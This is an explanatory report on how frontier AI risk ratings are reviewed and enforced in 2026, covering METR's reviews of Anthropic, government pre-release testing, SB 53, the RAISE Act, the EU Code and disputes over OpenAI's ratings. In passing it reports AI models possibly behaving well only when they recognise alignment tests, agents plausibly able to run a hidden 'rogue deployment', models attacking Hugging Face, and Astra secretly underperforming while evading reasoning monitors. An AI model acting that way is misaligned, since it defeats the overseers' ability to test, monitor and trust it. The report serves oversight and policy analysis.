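In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, again without redactions. It reached the same verdict on the risk but found several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved well during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a company does not have when deciding whether to release a model.

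METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the employee survey on which Anthropic had mainly based its ruling. METR received the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and an internal critique of the report. It also had answers to more than two dozen questions from its previous review.

The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

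Five respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had changed their minds. It chose these five because their answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worried employees. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It did find that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a "no", had never directly answered the question.

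METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers. The questions covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and the form's title revealed which ruling depended on the replies. A separate objection to the case's logic was that even if AI could not replace every researcher, it might run all the experiments while humans chose the direction, and progress could still accelerate dangerously.

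METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. It published a second version of the review, in which it dropped two objections and assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey count, but the ruling on the model did not change.

METR came closer to contradicting a ruling when it reviewed the August Risk Report and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic ruled in November that it had met the threshold, but cited its expectations about future models. It is unclear how much METR's work influenced the decision. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't, and thought it should request one next time.

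These reviews also arrived late. METR began its formal work on the automated-research section on 6 March and published on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Under the current policy, Anthropic sends a report to its formal reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. By then the two officers have already made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

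### Who controls what reviewers publish

For the May review, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and a general right to veto publication, but used neither. Still, readers cannot tell whether a reviewer softened a draft because the company could block it. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Anthropic's policy already promises that its formal reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

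OpenAI kept similar control when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without some of the usual restrictions, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR had also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist when it evaluated GPT-5 a year earlier, and those answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading (METR's *Progress Report*, 2025). Such answers are useful only if they are honest, which a reviewer may be unable to check.

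METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR tested their most capable internal models and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

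METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. In the list published with METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 of 15 model evaluations since March 2023 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A reviewer of a closed model, particularly an unreleased one, depends on access that the company can refuse next time.

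There are also few qualified reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology objected to an OpenAI policy blueprint partly because it called for third-party audits when neither the methods nor a body of certified assessors existed. People move between the organisations involved. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists contributors and advisers who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's emergency services office (Ziosi, 2026). Such moves make it harder to find an expert with no past or likely future ties to the companies, though they do not show bias.

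### Government testing before release

A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

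Agencies examined Astra before its release, and Brockman said they had reported nothing that OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web considered this less reassuring than it sounded, because the order did not require the agencies' approval, and concluded that OpenAI's own classification "remains the binding one".

Government testers can still influence a rating. Suppose a developer has rated its model High, and an agency finds that the model can break into hardened systems on its own. The developer would have strong reasons to reconsider the rating, especially if it sells to the government, but under the June order it could keep the rating and release the model.

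The government has stronger powers outside that order. On 12 June, it issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. A developer may therefore decide that it cannot safely refuse a "voluntary" request. However, the directive did not change Anthropic's findings about the models, and no agency can issue a rating of its own.

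### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' voluntary policies into legal duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Keep a safety framework, assess each covered model and report to the Commission |
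| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Commission enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These developers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

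California's law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy does. According to a committee analysis reproduced by California Compute, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's policy sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore fall below OpenAI's High threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

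SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The ban could apply to a rating that a company knew was false. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect an honest mistake about a model near a threshold.

Companies sign the EU Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes the fines. The Code asks companies to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the company's documents are inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. These powers apply once the model is on the market, so a company does not need the Commission to approve its rating before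 release.

California's law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a gap that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The attorney general is investigating the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over evidence that it never offered to METR, but this one came more than two months after the attack.

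### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

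The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by violating its own framework. It alleged that OpenAI had not put the framework's safeguards against a model's own misaligned actions, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, in place before deployment.

OpenAI disputed a watchdog's claim that it had broken California's new AI safety law. It said the misalignment safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's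 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes measures that mostly target human attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures do little to address the alleged breach, which concerned what the model might do by itself.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the documents were ambiguous. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

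OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, but it did so in the same document that announced the model's rating. It could have amended the framework first. It also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no definitive test for it, so the extra safeguards did not apply.

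To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to show that the framework required the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The state would not have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was actually High, because OpenAI had already chosen to treat it as High. If OpenAI had rated the model below High, the Midas Project could not have made this claim. The law can therefore make a cautious rating riskier for a company than a lower one.

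The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the allegation. Journalists wrote about it again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the disputed safeguards are meant to catch models that act against their developers' intentions (Fortune, 2026). The attack makes the safeguards look more important, but it does not show whether the framework required them in February.

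### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second kind of complaint, that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to GPT-5.6 or Astra even though its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, set out numbered tiers for dangerous capabilities (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

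The omission matters little for cybersecurity, because the description of Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold, which OpenAI had already said Astra met. It matters more for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Such monitors had mostly failed to catch Astra when OpenAI told it to underperform secretly, so a reader could reasonably ask whether OpenAI thought that result put Astra in Tier 2.

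The framework's text gives OpenAI a possible defence, because its promise to estimate risks with tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework also labels most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

The February complaint would also be harder to repeat under the new framework, because it commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards suited to a model's capabilities without listing the safeguards each tier requires. The Preparedness Framework is more specific, but OpenAI now designates the newer document as its framework under California law.

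### Enforcing rules that companies write

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to follow its framework, but let the company choose the thresholds, select the tests and interpret the results. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

This gives companies a reason to write vague rules. In August 2025, xAI adopted a policy that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could spot the conflict because the rule included a number. Since June 2026, xAI's framework has had no numerical thresholds, so a similar release would be much harder to challenge.

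Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to separate its legal commitments from its more detailed voluntary ones. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had complied with the framework without knowing whether it had kept its more demanding voluntary commitments.

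A company may also decide whether its own rule applies. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google first said its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had run additional safety tests. Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

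California's fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter a company that would lose $500 million by holding back a model, though the company may worry about the publicity or an investigation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which is large enough to affect its decision about whether to delay.

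Gallagher proposes borrowing from financial accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight and companies do not choose the rules for their own audits. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's looser approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set good technical standards. His objection is strongest against writing test scores into law. A specialist body could revise its standards more often, and in the meantime outside reviewers could check a company's evidence against the thresholds the company has already published.
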